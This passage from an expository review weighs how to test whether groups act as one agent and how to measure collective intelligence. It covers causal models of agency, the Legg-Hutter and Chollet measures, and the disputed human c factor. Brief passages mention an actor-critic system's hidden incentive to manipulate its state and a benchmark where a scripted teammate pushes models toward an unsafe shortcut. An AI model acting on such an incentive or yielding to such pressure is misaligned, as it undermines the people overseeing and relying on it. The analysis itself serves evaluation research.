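Taxonomies built from failures also lack a baseline. An agent may drift from the task just as often in successful runs, but examining only failed runs cannot show whether it does. In a month without a collision, annotators would have nothing to label for the delivery robots, so all five versions would get the same blank report. If the timers in version D eventually caused a crash, one annotator might blame the design and another might blame the robots' failure to respond to each other.

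### Repeating the measurement

Two testers can agree on a system only if it behaves similarly for both. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) set out to compare two ways for agents to warn each other about failed attempts. One gave the agent a summary of earlier failures before it started, and the other inserted a warning into a tool's response when the agent repeated an action from a failed attempt. A third set-up had no warnings. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and handled simulated customer-service requests for a shop.

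On the first attempt at each task there were no earlier failures to report, so all three set-ups should have performed the same. Yet on 100 tasks, the summary set-up beat the inserted-warning set-up by 18 percentage points, and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the summary set-up scored 3 points lower than the inserted-warning set-up.

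Much of this is sampling error. Of the 100 tasks, 68 had the same result with and without inserted warnings, 21 succeeded only without them, and 11 succeeded only with them, so the success rate was 10 points lower with warnings. If a coin toss had decided each of the 32 tasks whose results differed, the gap would have had a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 points, so a gap of 10 would not be very unusual. With the second seed, the gap was 0.

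Seven of the ten published coordination methods that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reviewed have reported gains below this noise floor. Those gains may still be real, because the floor applies to one model and one benchmark, and in smaller tests it did not carry over to another model or another kind of task. But a gain of a few points in a single comparison is weak evidence that a coordination method works. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy recommend repeating comparisons on the same tasks and separately scoring the attempts in which the coordination mechanism had something to do. Their own study had only 8 to 17 informative pairs of that kind, too few to detect a medium-sized benefit.

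Interaction records can be just as unstable. Destefanis and Aste collected part of their data twice, with identical prompts and the same model version. On the chained task, the collections agreed closely. On the pooled specification, messaging differed significantly in 13 of 27 configurations; in one, the averages were 31.4 and 2.0 messages per run. Doubling the team multiplied messages by an estimated 3.4 in one collection and 5.4 in the other. The collections overlapped in time, so a gradual change in the model probably doesn't explain the difference. Destefanis and Aste think the chain leaves agents little choice about whom to talk to, while the pooled specification lets each team organise itself differently.

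They conclude that a configuration has a distribution of behaviours and a single run is one sample from it. Even with ten runs, the margin of error on a success rate is about 30 percentage points. A month of video at the door is also one sample, and in version E the first collision could happen the next month.

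## When a group counts as one agent, and what its intelligence would be

Before measuring a group's intelligence, a tester has to decide whether that intelligence is supposed to belong to the group, its members, or whoever organised them. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a case where the answer is not obvious. When a US Navy ship sailed near land, its navigation team worked out its position every few minutes. Sailors on each side sighted landmarks and read their bearings, another wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew each one as a line on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position. No sailor did the whole calculation, and Hutchins argued that the team and its instruments formed a cognitive system with abilities that differed from those of any member.

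An ant colony is a harder case, because no ant has anything like the plotter's view of the chart. In 1989, Simon Goss and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with a short and a long branch. These ants leave a scent as they walk and tend to follow the strongest trail. Ants that take the short branch return sooner, so scent builds up faster there, and soon most ants use it. The colony finds the shorter route even though no ant needs to compare the two.

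### Consistent members and an inconsistent group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises their view that such a group must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share beliefs or desires.

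Suppose three inspectors vote on whether to withdraw a delivery robot from service, and worn brakes are the only possible reason.

| | The brakes are worn | Worn brakes require withdrawal | The robot must be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Farah | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each inspector is consistent, but the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The problem extends beyond majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it allows every consistent set of individual views, gives all members equal weight, and treats all the statements alike.

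The panel can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion from them. It then withdraws the robot, although two of the three inspectors think the robot should stay. This is a good argument for group agency, because a group that reasons consistently may have to hold a view that most of its members reject. An observer therefore can't always discover the group's view by polling its members.

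The panel's decision still follows from three people's votes and a rule, so there is no need for a fourth agent. But outsiders rarely know every vote and rule inside a government or a large company, and they can often predict what it will do from its stated aims and beliefs.

### Predicting a group as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if someone can successfully predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. The group doesn't need a leader or a shared intention of the kind Bratman describes, and its members may have different goals, as buyers and sellers in a market do.

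To apply the test, a researcher first builds a low-level model that represents each member separately. Each variable in the model, such as an action or a reward, has a mechanism, which is the rule that sets its value. A member's mechanism is its policy. The member counts as an agent with a given goal if its policy adapts so that it remains the best response to that goal however the other mechanisms are set.

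The researcher then builds a high-level model in which one agent with one goal replaces several members. One translation, τ, turns low-level outcomes into high-level ones, and another, ω, does the same for interventions, which are changes an experimenter makes to the mechanisms.

Finally, the two models have to agree. The researcher can make a change *y* in the low-level model, let the members respond, and translate the outcome *V*. Or the researcher can translate the change first and read the outcome *V*\* from the high-level model. Both routes must give the same probabilities:

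*P*( τ(*V*) after *y* ) = *P*( *V*\* after ω(*y*) )

This must hold when nobody intervenes and under every intervention that has a translation. A month of video at the robots' door tests only the first case.

The ant experiment shows why the interventions matter. Goss and colleagues also ran a version in which they added the short branch after the ants had been using the long one for half an hour. Most of the ants stayed on the long branch because the scent was already there. A model in which the colony seeks the shortest route predicts the original result but not this one. A tester could assign the colony the more modest goal of following the strongest scent, but that adds little to a description of the individual ants.

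Agents that completely share a goal may still not act as one agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, both get 1 if they both choose 0, and otherwise they get nothing. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there, much like the ants on the long branch. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 and 1. A pair stuck at 0 is in equilibrium, and so coordinated in the game-theoretic sense, but it does not behave as one agent. It would if each agent correctly assumed that the other would adapt.

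### The actor, the critic and the five countries

A common design for learning programs, called actor-critic, has two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its goal is accuracy. The actor chooses the action, and its goal is a high prediction from the critic. Neither part has the goal of getting reward.

Suppose a good state gives a reward 80% of the time and a bad state 20%. Action 0 leads to the good state with probability 0.3, and action 1 with probability 0.9. An accurate critic predicts a reward probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 for action 0 and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the two states' payoffs, the predictions become 0.62 and 0.26, and the actor changes to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two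 models agree in general for changes to the payoffs, to the effects of the actions, or to the action itself.

This result solves a puzzle from earlier work. Analyzing the actor and the critic separately had suggested that neither had an incentive to manipulate the state, although the system as a whole seems to have one. A safety tester who checked each part separately could miss that incentive. However, the proof assumes that the critic is always accurate. While a real critic is still learning, its mistakes can lead the actor away from reward, and the single-agent model would then make poor predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe the outcome of learning but not the learning process.

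They also ran a simulation to see how far different voting rules make countries behave like agents. In it, 1,000 citizens are divided among five countries, and each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total, to degrees that differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers weakened the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium. They trained a neural network to translate each intervention into changes in the preferences of five imaginary agents, one per country. The table compares the errors on 500 new interventions with those of a baseline that always predicts no change in pollution.

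| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error of the five-agent model | Baseline error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Payments make it worthwhile to report preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the highest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

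The 88.6% under median voting is better evidence than the 95.0% that a vote can turn a crowd into something like an agent. Under the rule that produced the 95.0%, the citizens' preferences always add up to a national preference of exactly the form the model assumes, whereas under median voting they might not.

Under a random dictator, the country follows one person's goal perfectly in any single draw, and it is hard to predict only because the goal changes with the draw. If the dictator were the same person every time, the country would be easy to predict as one agent, even though the other citizens contributed nothing. Much the same is true of the delivery robots in version C, which obey a central scheduler. A group can therefore pass the test even if only one of its parts makes the decisions.

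### Goals that explain nothing

The test also needs to restrict which goals are allowed, because it is easy to invent a goal that fits any behavior. If an agent values every outcome equally, whatever it does is a best response. A model that assigns this goal never makes a false prediction, because it doesn't rule out any behavior. Without a restriction, a rock or any collection of rocks would count as a perfectly rational agent.

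Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They use this definition to prove, roughly, that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member's policy responds to the other mechanisms and the high-level model preserves all the information the group acts on. This would exclude the robots in version D, whose timers run the same way whatever happens around them.

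But the definition still lets in some trivial cases. For example, a robot might switch to an arbitrary new route whenever its delivery priorities change. Its policy varies, and every route is a best response to a constant goal, which values all outcomes equally, so the robot counts as a non-trivial agent with that goal. A tester should also require that some of the things the group could have done would have served the goal less well.

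### Agency and the choice of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices like these, which they call a reference frame. They reach this conclusion by arguing that each of four conditions for agency depends on a choice by the observer.

- **A boundary.** Someone who feels their way with a stick may or may not count the stick as part of themselves. Similarly, the navigation team may or may not include the chart and the compass.
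- **A source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its own fall. But the answer depends on which causes the observer models, and if a tester leaves the scheduler out of version C, the robots appear to act on their own.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that links each input to an action is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

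The robots in version B follow the rule "north first". They respond to each other's positions, but the rule never changes. The adaptation condition in Jørgensen and colleagues' definition requires a change of policy, so it would exclude these robots along with the timers. It would probably exclude the ant colony too, if the modeller treats an ant's lifelong habit of following scent as its policy.

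Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. Their argument gives more support to the claim that an observer needs a frame than to the claim that any frame is as good as another. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two physicists who state their frames can reconcile their measurements. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a reason to prefer one frame, which is close to Jørgensen and colleagues' approach.

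Biology may offer a less arbitrary boundary. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) defines an autonomous system as one that itself regenerates the constraints that hold it together, and adds that agency requires anticipation. An ant colony raises new workers and repairs its nest, so it seems more autonomous in this sense than a fleet of robots that depends on a workshop.

Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, objects to relying on behaviour alone. He argues that trustworthy agency also requires intentional action, an understanding of the norms that apply, and someone who can be held accountable. His argument is compatible with using prediction to detect collective agents, but it implies that a group could pass the prediction test and still not be trustworthy.

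### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Once a tester accepts a group as one agent, definitions of individual intelligence can in principle apply to it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared many definitions by psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

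Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves the weight. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so any practical test has to approximate it.

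In this formula, an agent is a rule that turns its history of observations, rewards and actions into a next action. It can have anything inside, such as a ship's crew or, in Legg and Hutter's example, "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". But each environment supplies one stream of observations and accepts one action at a time, so the tester has to decide which members of a group see the observations and how to combine their proposals into a single action. The three inspectors could get different scores with different voting rules, even if their individual abilities stayed the same.

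The formula also ignores how much time and computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a huge table of stored answers. A team could therefore deliberate for a month between two moves, or add a thousand advisers, without a penalty. Ignoring these resources makes sense if the aim is to measure what a system can do, but it makes the formula a poor basis for comparing a large team with a small one.

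The preference for simple environments may be unfair to teams as well. Groups presumably have their main advantage in large tasks with many different parts, which tend to take longer to describe, and an environment that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

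A more fundamental objection is that the scores depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to a program's length, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer can follow, even "do nothing", there is a machine on which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

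They start from an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it dominates the sum. The same method can also lower an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own machine, can score almost 0 on another machine where the maximum is almost 1. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly notes that, on a suitable machine, any single environment can determine an agent's score almost exactly.

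Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring it to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, instead fix one machine and test agents on randomly generated programs. Two testers who use the same machine should get similar scores, but using another machine could reverse the ranking of two teams.

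### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

A team can be very good at a task because it has practised for years or because someone gave it the answers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore separates skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills across a stated range of tasks, allowing for how hard it is to generalise to them. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A giant table of stored answers could score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure, but under Chollet's definition it would get no credit for the answers its maker had put into it.

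Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single absolute scale and argues that tests should use human intelligence as the reference point. To make comparisons fair, he wants tests to assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. His ARC benchmark uses abstract puzzles for this reason. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a practical guide for research, not as the only correct one.

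He mentions groups only briefly, noting that pooling people over time can increase generality, though only incrementally. To apply his definition to a team, a tester has to decide how to count its members' experience. Suppose ten people practise together for an hour and reach a level of skill that takes one person five hours. The team learns five times as fast by the clock, but it uses ten person-hours instead of five, so by that measure it is half as efficient. Ten copies of one language model raise a similar problem, because the tester could count the model's training once or ten times. And since the definition counts knowledge and experience but not computation, running more copies might not lower the measured efficiency.

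Under the definition, the pair of robots in version B fairly clearly gets no credit for acquiring the rule "north first", which counts as prior knowledge because the engineer supplied it. The pair would get some credit if the robots had worked out the rule after a few near misses.

The navigation team is a less clear case, because much of its skill lies in charts and instruments that other people made. If the chart is part of the team, the tester should count the centuries of surveying behind it as part of the team's prior experience. Hutchins reported that the gyrocompass failed as the ship entered harbour, and the sailors had to use a magnetic compass and add several corrections to each bearing. Over many attempts, they settled into a way of sharing the arithmetic that nobody had planned. By Chollet's standard, that adjustment is better evidence of the team's own intelligence than years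 of routine position fixes.

### Measuring generality instead

Some researchers would prefer to drop the word "intelligence" from evaluation. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that tests of intelligence depend on three assumptions. Generality is the idea that a system should do well across many tasks. Stability is the idea that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence. Realism is the idea that a real underlying property explains the scores, as the proposed c factor is meant to do for human groups. Dhar and colleagues keep only generality, which they define as average performance over a distribution of tasks:

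*G*(*M*) = Σ *Q*(*t*) *f*(*M*, *t*)

Here *f* is how well system *M* does on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* is how likely the task is to come up. They imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. An engineer who assumes that only handball and badminton matter builds a robot that fails at polo. Training the robot for the whole range of sports avoids this, and the engineer doesn't have to assume that athletic intelligence exists.

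Dhar and colleagues argue against intelligence tests by showing that language models rank differently on ARC than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is weak evidence, because people may prefer an answer for its style. Dhar and colleagues also anticipate the objection that intelligence is real, and reply that overlap between tasks could explain why some systems do well on many of them, so an evaluator does not need to assume a hidden property.

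Their proposal suits engineers, who can set *Q* to the deliveries they expect in a particular building. But someone still has to choose how to weight the tasks, which is the choice that troubled Legg and Hutter. The formula is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's, except that the tester chooses the weights directly instead of taking them from a reference machine. Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", and two companies could reasonably disagree about what it should represent.

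An average can also hide whether a system fails at easy tasks or only at hard ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the reciprocal of how widely a system's successes are spread across levels of difficulty. On this measure alone, a more capable system can score lower. By their formula, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11, while one that solves everything only up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.22. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing systems of similar ability.

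Measuring a group's generality still requires deciding who belongs to the group and how to combine the members' answers into one. The score also doesn't show whether all the members contribute or one member does everything.

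## Group intelligence as a common factor across tasks

Calling a group intelligent seems to imply that groups which do well on one task also tend to do well on others. An average score doesn't show this, because a tester can average any group's scores even if success at one task is unrelated to success at another. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren with good marks in one subject usually had good marks in the rest. He summarised this pattern with a single number for each child, which psychologists now call *g*, or general intelligence.

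In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They call it collective intelligence, or *c*, and define it as a group's general ability across a "wide variety of tasks".

### How factor analysis works

In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three people worked on five tasks together. To analyse results like these, a researcher rescales each task's scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tasks. Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for those correlations. With a single factor, the model is

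*z* = λ*c* + *e*

*z* is a group's score on a task, and *c* is its score on the factor, which is the same for every task. The loading λ is the correlation between the task and the factor, and *e* is everything specific to that task, including luck. If the model holds, the correlation between two tasks equals the product of their loadings. The table shows the correlations between task scores across the 40 groups, with the loadings that *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) lists for the tasks.

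| Task | Loading | Puzzles | Typing | Shopping | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 0.73 | | | | |
| Typing | 0.69 | 0.50 | | | |
| Planning a shopping trip | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | | |
| Moral judgement | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 | |
| Brainstorming | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

For puzzles and typing, the loadings predict a correlation of 0.73 × 0.69 = 0.50, which matches the observed correlation. For typing and brainstorming, they predict 0.22, but the observed correlation was 0.13.

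The factor explains λ² of the variance in each task, which is 53% for the puzzles but only 10% for brainstorming. The average over the five tasks is 31%. Woolley and colleagues also report a higher figure, 43%, which is the one later papers usually compare. It comes from an earlier step in the calculation and includes some variance that the tasks do not share. If *k* tasks all correlate equally at *r*, this figure is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Five tasks with a correlation of 0.28, the average in the table, would give 42%. But five unrelated tasks would still give 20%, and three would give 33%, so the figure means little without the number of tasks.

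### What a factor shows about causes

Suppose an engineer tests 40 pairs of delivery robots on five jobs and finds one strong factor. The best pairs may work together better, or they may just have newer batteries, which help with every job. Either explanation could produce the same correlations.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the pattern would appear without such a capacity if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests happened to share some of them. For groups, *c* might also just reflect good teamwork. Rowe and colleagues cite an analysis of 138 studies in which one factor summarised the quality of teamwork and correlated at 0.27 with team performance.

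A factor also describes differences between groups, not the ability of any one group. A tester cannot calculate *c* for one pair of robots without scores from many other pairs on the same tasks. If every pair performed equally well, a factor would have no differences to explain, however able the robots were.

### What Woolley and colleagues found

The two studies involved 699 people in groups of two to five. Woolley and colleagues chose tasks from all four parts of a standard classification that sorts group tasks by the kind of coordination they need. After the main tasks, they gave each group a harder criterion task to test whether *c* could predict how well the group did on it.

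In the first study, the criterion task was a game of checkers against a computer. The result correlated 0.52 with *c*, but only 0.18 with the members' average intelligence and 0.13 with the highest member's intelligence, neither of which was statistically significant. This is good evidence that *c* predicts something beyond the tasks used to calculate it. However, the typing score alone correlated 0.44 with the result, so combining five tasks improved the prediction only modestly.

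The second study had 152 groups. The first factor explained 44% of the variance and the next only 20%. Groups had to design a house, garage and pool under strict building rules, and *c* again predicted the result better than members' intelligence did. Among 63 people who did the design task alone, intelligence correlated with scores at 0.33, while the average intelligence of a group's members correlated with the group's score at 0.18. Woolley and colleagues take this as a sign that individual intelligence matters less in groups, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

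They also looked for characteristics of groups that go with a high *c*.

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Highest intelligence of any member | 0.19 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Variation in how often members spoke | −0.41 |

The test of social sensitivity asks people to judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Women scored higher on it, which seems to explain most of the link between the proportion of women in a group and *c*. Groups did worse when a few people did most of the talking, though only some groups wore the badges that recorded this. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

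The correlation for social skill (0.26) is not much larger than the one for intelligence (0.15), so the results don't show that social skill matters and intelligence doesn't. They also don't show that equal turn-taking makes groups perform better, because people may talk more evenly when the work is going well.

### Weak correlations and statistical artefacts

Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and concluded that the evidence for *c* was weak. They argued that the factor explains little of the variance in many of the tasks, as with brainstorming in the table, and that two artefacts may have inflated the correlations.

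One of these is low effort. A group that stops trying will do badly at everything, and a few such groups can make unrelated tasks look related. Suppose that among 38 of 40 groups, success at one task is unrelated to success at another, and that the other two groups have given up and score three standard deviations below the rest on every task. Those two groups alone would produce a correlation of about 0.30 between any two tasks, slightly more than the average in the table. In the first study, the worst scores in typing and brainstorming were only about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. The example therefore shows that a few groups can strongly affect such correlations, but not that low effort produced the ones in the study.

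The other artefact arises because the data are nested, with each group made up of individuals. Groups with abler members may do better at most tasks even if working together adds nothing.

In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the evidence about the weaker tasks. They also said the data did not support the claim that effort and members' abilities had inflated the correlations, but agreed that researchers needed better measures.

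Rowe and colleagues partly support this reply. They found that 163 of 171 correlations between group tasks in 12 samples were positive. Some statisticians want a factor to explain at least 50% of the variance in its tasks on average, and *c* explained only about 30% across eight samples. But *g* also explained only 30% when 85 students took a four-part IQ test individually, so a critic who rejects *c* by this standard may have to reject some ordinary intelligence tests too.

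The argument about members' abilities is partly about how to define *c*. If *c* is a group's general ability, a team of brilliant people has a high *c* even if they gain nothing from each other. But Woolley and colleagues also wanted *c* to predict performance beyond what members' abilities explain, and the objection is serious for that purpose.

### Is it just the members' IQ?

Bates and Gupta raised this objection in 2017, drawing on three studies of 106 groups in total. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that they found members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences in group scores. If that is right, the group intelligence factor, *c*, mostly reflects the general intelligence, *g*, of the individual members.

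An 80% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. In the five samples that Rowe and colleagues reviewed in 2021, the correlation between average IQ and *c* was only 0.19. It averaged 0.10 in samples from Woolley and her collaborators and 0.32 in two independent samples. Bates and Gupta's statistical method may explain some of this gap because it can allow for measurement error, which weakens ordinary correlations.

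The choice of tasks is probably a more important reason. Bates and Gupta used several tasks close to ordinary IQ tests, such as abstract visual puzzles and words with missing letters. Members' IQ should matter a lot on these tasks, since one clever member can often find the answer and show it to the others. It should matter less in negotiating or typing a shared document. So both results could be correct for the tasks each study used, but then the definition's "wide variety of tasks" is too vague to settle what *c* is.

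The largest dataset supports an intermediate view. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for one general factor, *c*. How a group worked together best predicted *c*, followed by members' individual skill and the group's composition. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, almost the same as in the 2010 study.

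Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that this analysis was not exhaustive. It pooled the researchers' own studies, about half of them published, and left out other published tests of collective intelligence, most of which had reached different conclusions. The large sample therefore gives a precise estimate for one laboratory's battery of tasks, but it doesn't show that the factor would also appear with a different set of tasks.

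### Independent replications

Rowe and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 samples, only seven of which were independent of Woolley and her collaborators. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced *c* in every attempt, but every independent attempt failed partly or completely.

This pattern is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. The independent studies tended to use different tasks and fewer of them. For instance, Barlow and Dennis used only three tests in online groups and rejected the factor. Their first factor explained 42% of the variance, about the same as in 2010, but with three tests it would explain 33% even if the tests were unrelated. Rowe and colleagues also calculated that about 80% of studies had too few groups to detect a realistic correlation reliably.

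They then combined eight samples, with 857 groups, to see how well *c* predicts performance on criterion tasks. The average correlation was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), which explains about 7% of the variance. That may be useful for comparing many teams but is little help in judging any one of them. Results also varied widely between samples. In the largest, 248 teams in an online video game, *c* correlated at −0.15 with how much the teams learned over six months. Seven of the eight samples came from Woolley and her collaborators, so this is not an independent check either.

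Three earlier meta-analyses put the correlation between members' IQ and group performance at 0.28, about the same as the figure for *c*. In five samples that also measured members' IQ, the average correlation between IQ and the criterion tasks was only 0.06, but this is weak evidence that *c* predicts better than IQ, because the earlier meta-analyses covered many more studies. Rowe and colleagues advise organisations to keep using individual IQ tests until the evidence for *c* improves.

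Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report that two factors fit better than one, roughly corresponding to acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. Their 85 students in 29 groups appear to be the same ones that the 2021 review had already included from Rowe's doctoral thesis, so this isn't a new replication, and 29 groups are very few to determine the number of factors. The paper also cites a review that may explain much of the disagreement. In it, Graf-Drasch and colleagues found one factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning, but several for ill-structured tasks, such as planning, creative work and resolving conflicts.

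### One factor or three?

Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, report strong support for a "hierarchical three-factor model" made up of collective memory, attention and reasoning. *Understanding Collective Intelligence* describes the theory these factors come from. Roughly, the factors concern how a group keeps track of who knows what, what its members are working on and which goals they pursue. The three-factor model did better than the alternative models, especially in established groups.

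The new paper's dataset has 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups, exactly the same numbers as the 2021 analysis, and the two papers share two authors. The data are almost certainly the same, so the new paper reanalyzes the old evidence and is not another replication of *c*.

The two models can be combined in a hierarchy. Three narrower factors explain why some tasks correlate more strongly than others, and one general factor explains why those three factors correlate. Psychologists often describe individual intelligence this way, with *g* at the top. A group could have a meaningful overall score and still be better at remembering than at reasoning.

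However, a good fit for this kind of model is weak evidence for the general factor at the top. Suppose memory and attention correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with the third ability at 0.4. A general factor with loadings of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.57 reproduces all three correlations exactly. Almost any three positive correlations can be reproduced this way, because there are three loadings to choose and only three numbers to match. The data can therefore show that one narrow factor is not enough, but they cannot distinguish a real general ability from three abilities that happen to correlate. Kommol and colleagues would need other evidence for that, such as an intervention that improves all three abilities at once.

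### General factors in language models

The same pattern is stronger among single language models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier study that found 66% for 591 models. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports 81.5% for 83 models in six areas of creative work. It calls this factor a "c-factor", but the *c* stands for creativity and the factor doesn't measure group intelligence.

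These figures depend on which models are included, so they don't prove that language models have more general intelligence than people, whose *g* usually explains less than half the variance. Newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, and many learned from similar text, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations whatever causes the improvement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor looked like a proxy for model size. Size may play the same part here as the batteries in the robot example.

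The size of the general factor also depends on which tests are used. In Krakauer's data, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning correlated at 0.96, while a coding test and a hard knowledge test correlated at only 0.04. A researcher who picked tests like the first two would find a huge general factor, and one who picked tests like the other two might find none. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* found a strong factor and concluded that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. A factor that explains a large share of the variance can mean that the models are general or that the tests are redundant.

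### No comparable analysis of AI teams

Nobody seems to have published a comparable factor analysis for groups of AI agents. *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering* (2023) describes earlier research that scored such groups by their average reward across test environments. An average doesn't show whether groups that succeed in one environment also tend to succeed in others. *Superminds Test* (2026) cites the 2010 study as a model for testing societies of agents with structured tasks, which is a step towards the data a factor analysis would need.

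*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing for a general factor in teams, but it rates single models as teammates rather than whole teams. The study puts each of 19 models in a small team where a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut, and scores the model on eight aspects of teamwork. In the published scores, sharing information and taking initiative correlate at about 0.87 across the models, but sharing information and handling conflict correlate at about −0.37, whereas a general factor would make both correlations positive.

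With 19 models, the negative correlation could be chance. It also depends on the scoring rule, which rewards a model for holding firm when a teammate demands a worse deal. Wu and colleagues found that models which did better on the other aspects of teamwork gave in more often. Deals reached by giving in still kept 93% of the best possible joint score, compared with 92% when a model held firm without fully succeeding. Scoring only the joint result might remove the negative correlation, so whether teamwork looks like one ability may depend on how the tester scores conflict handling.

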